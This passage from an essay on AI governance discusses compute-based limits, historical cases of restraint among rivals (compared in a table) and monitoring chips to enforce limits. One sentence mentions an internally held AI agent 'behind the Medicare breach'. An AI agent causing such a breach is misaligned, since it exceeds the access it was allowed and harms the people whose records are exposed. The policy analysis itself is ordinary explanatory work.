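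Deciding what a limit should apply to is also difficult. A drug regulator approves a particular molecule at a particular dose. The 2023 letter called for a pause on anything "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not define power. Legislators have since based limits on the amount of computation used in training, which is at least measurable. But Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could use less than a twentieth of the computation to match a model that had just reached the limit three years earlier. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, much as Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend adjusting a speed limit as evidence comes in. Each reduction would make the limit apply to more developers.

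### Where restraint has held

Rivals have sometimes accepted limits. In 1963, at the height of an arms race, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The table compares that agreement with the limits on medicines, biologists' 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research and OpenAI's pauses.

| Case | Who could enforce the limit | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Did rivals face the same limit? |
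|---|---|---|---|
| New medicines | A regulator that controls sales | Usually | Yes, in the same market |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mainly the scientists themselves, with public funders behind them | Often, since scientists publish | Yes |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, from 1963 | Nobody above the governments | Yes, from radioactive fallout | Partly, as France and China kept testing |
| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Only OpenAI | Hardly | No |

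The nuclear case is encouraging because the treaty held even though no higher authority enforced it and two countries stayed out. It held largely because each side could check on the other from a distance. But the three governments kept testing underground, which the treaty allowed and which was harder to detect. A limit on releasing AI models could have a similar result if companies kept their best systems for internal use, like the agent behind the Medicare breach.

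Training a leading model still takes huge data centres and specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Governments could monitor both to check whether developers were keeping to a limit, and could deny chips to those that weren't. This would work better for new models than for existing ones, since people can run many downloaded models on much less equipment.

Deployment is easiest to hold back when a use of AI already needs someone's permission. Utah could limit Nolla to 100 patients because the law lets only licensed people prescribe, and the state can end the pilot if the system does badly. But it has no such power over a general chatbot that tells a teenager which acne cream to buy.
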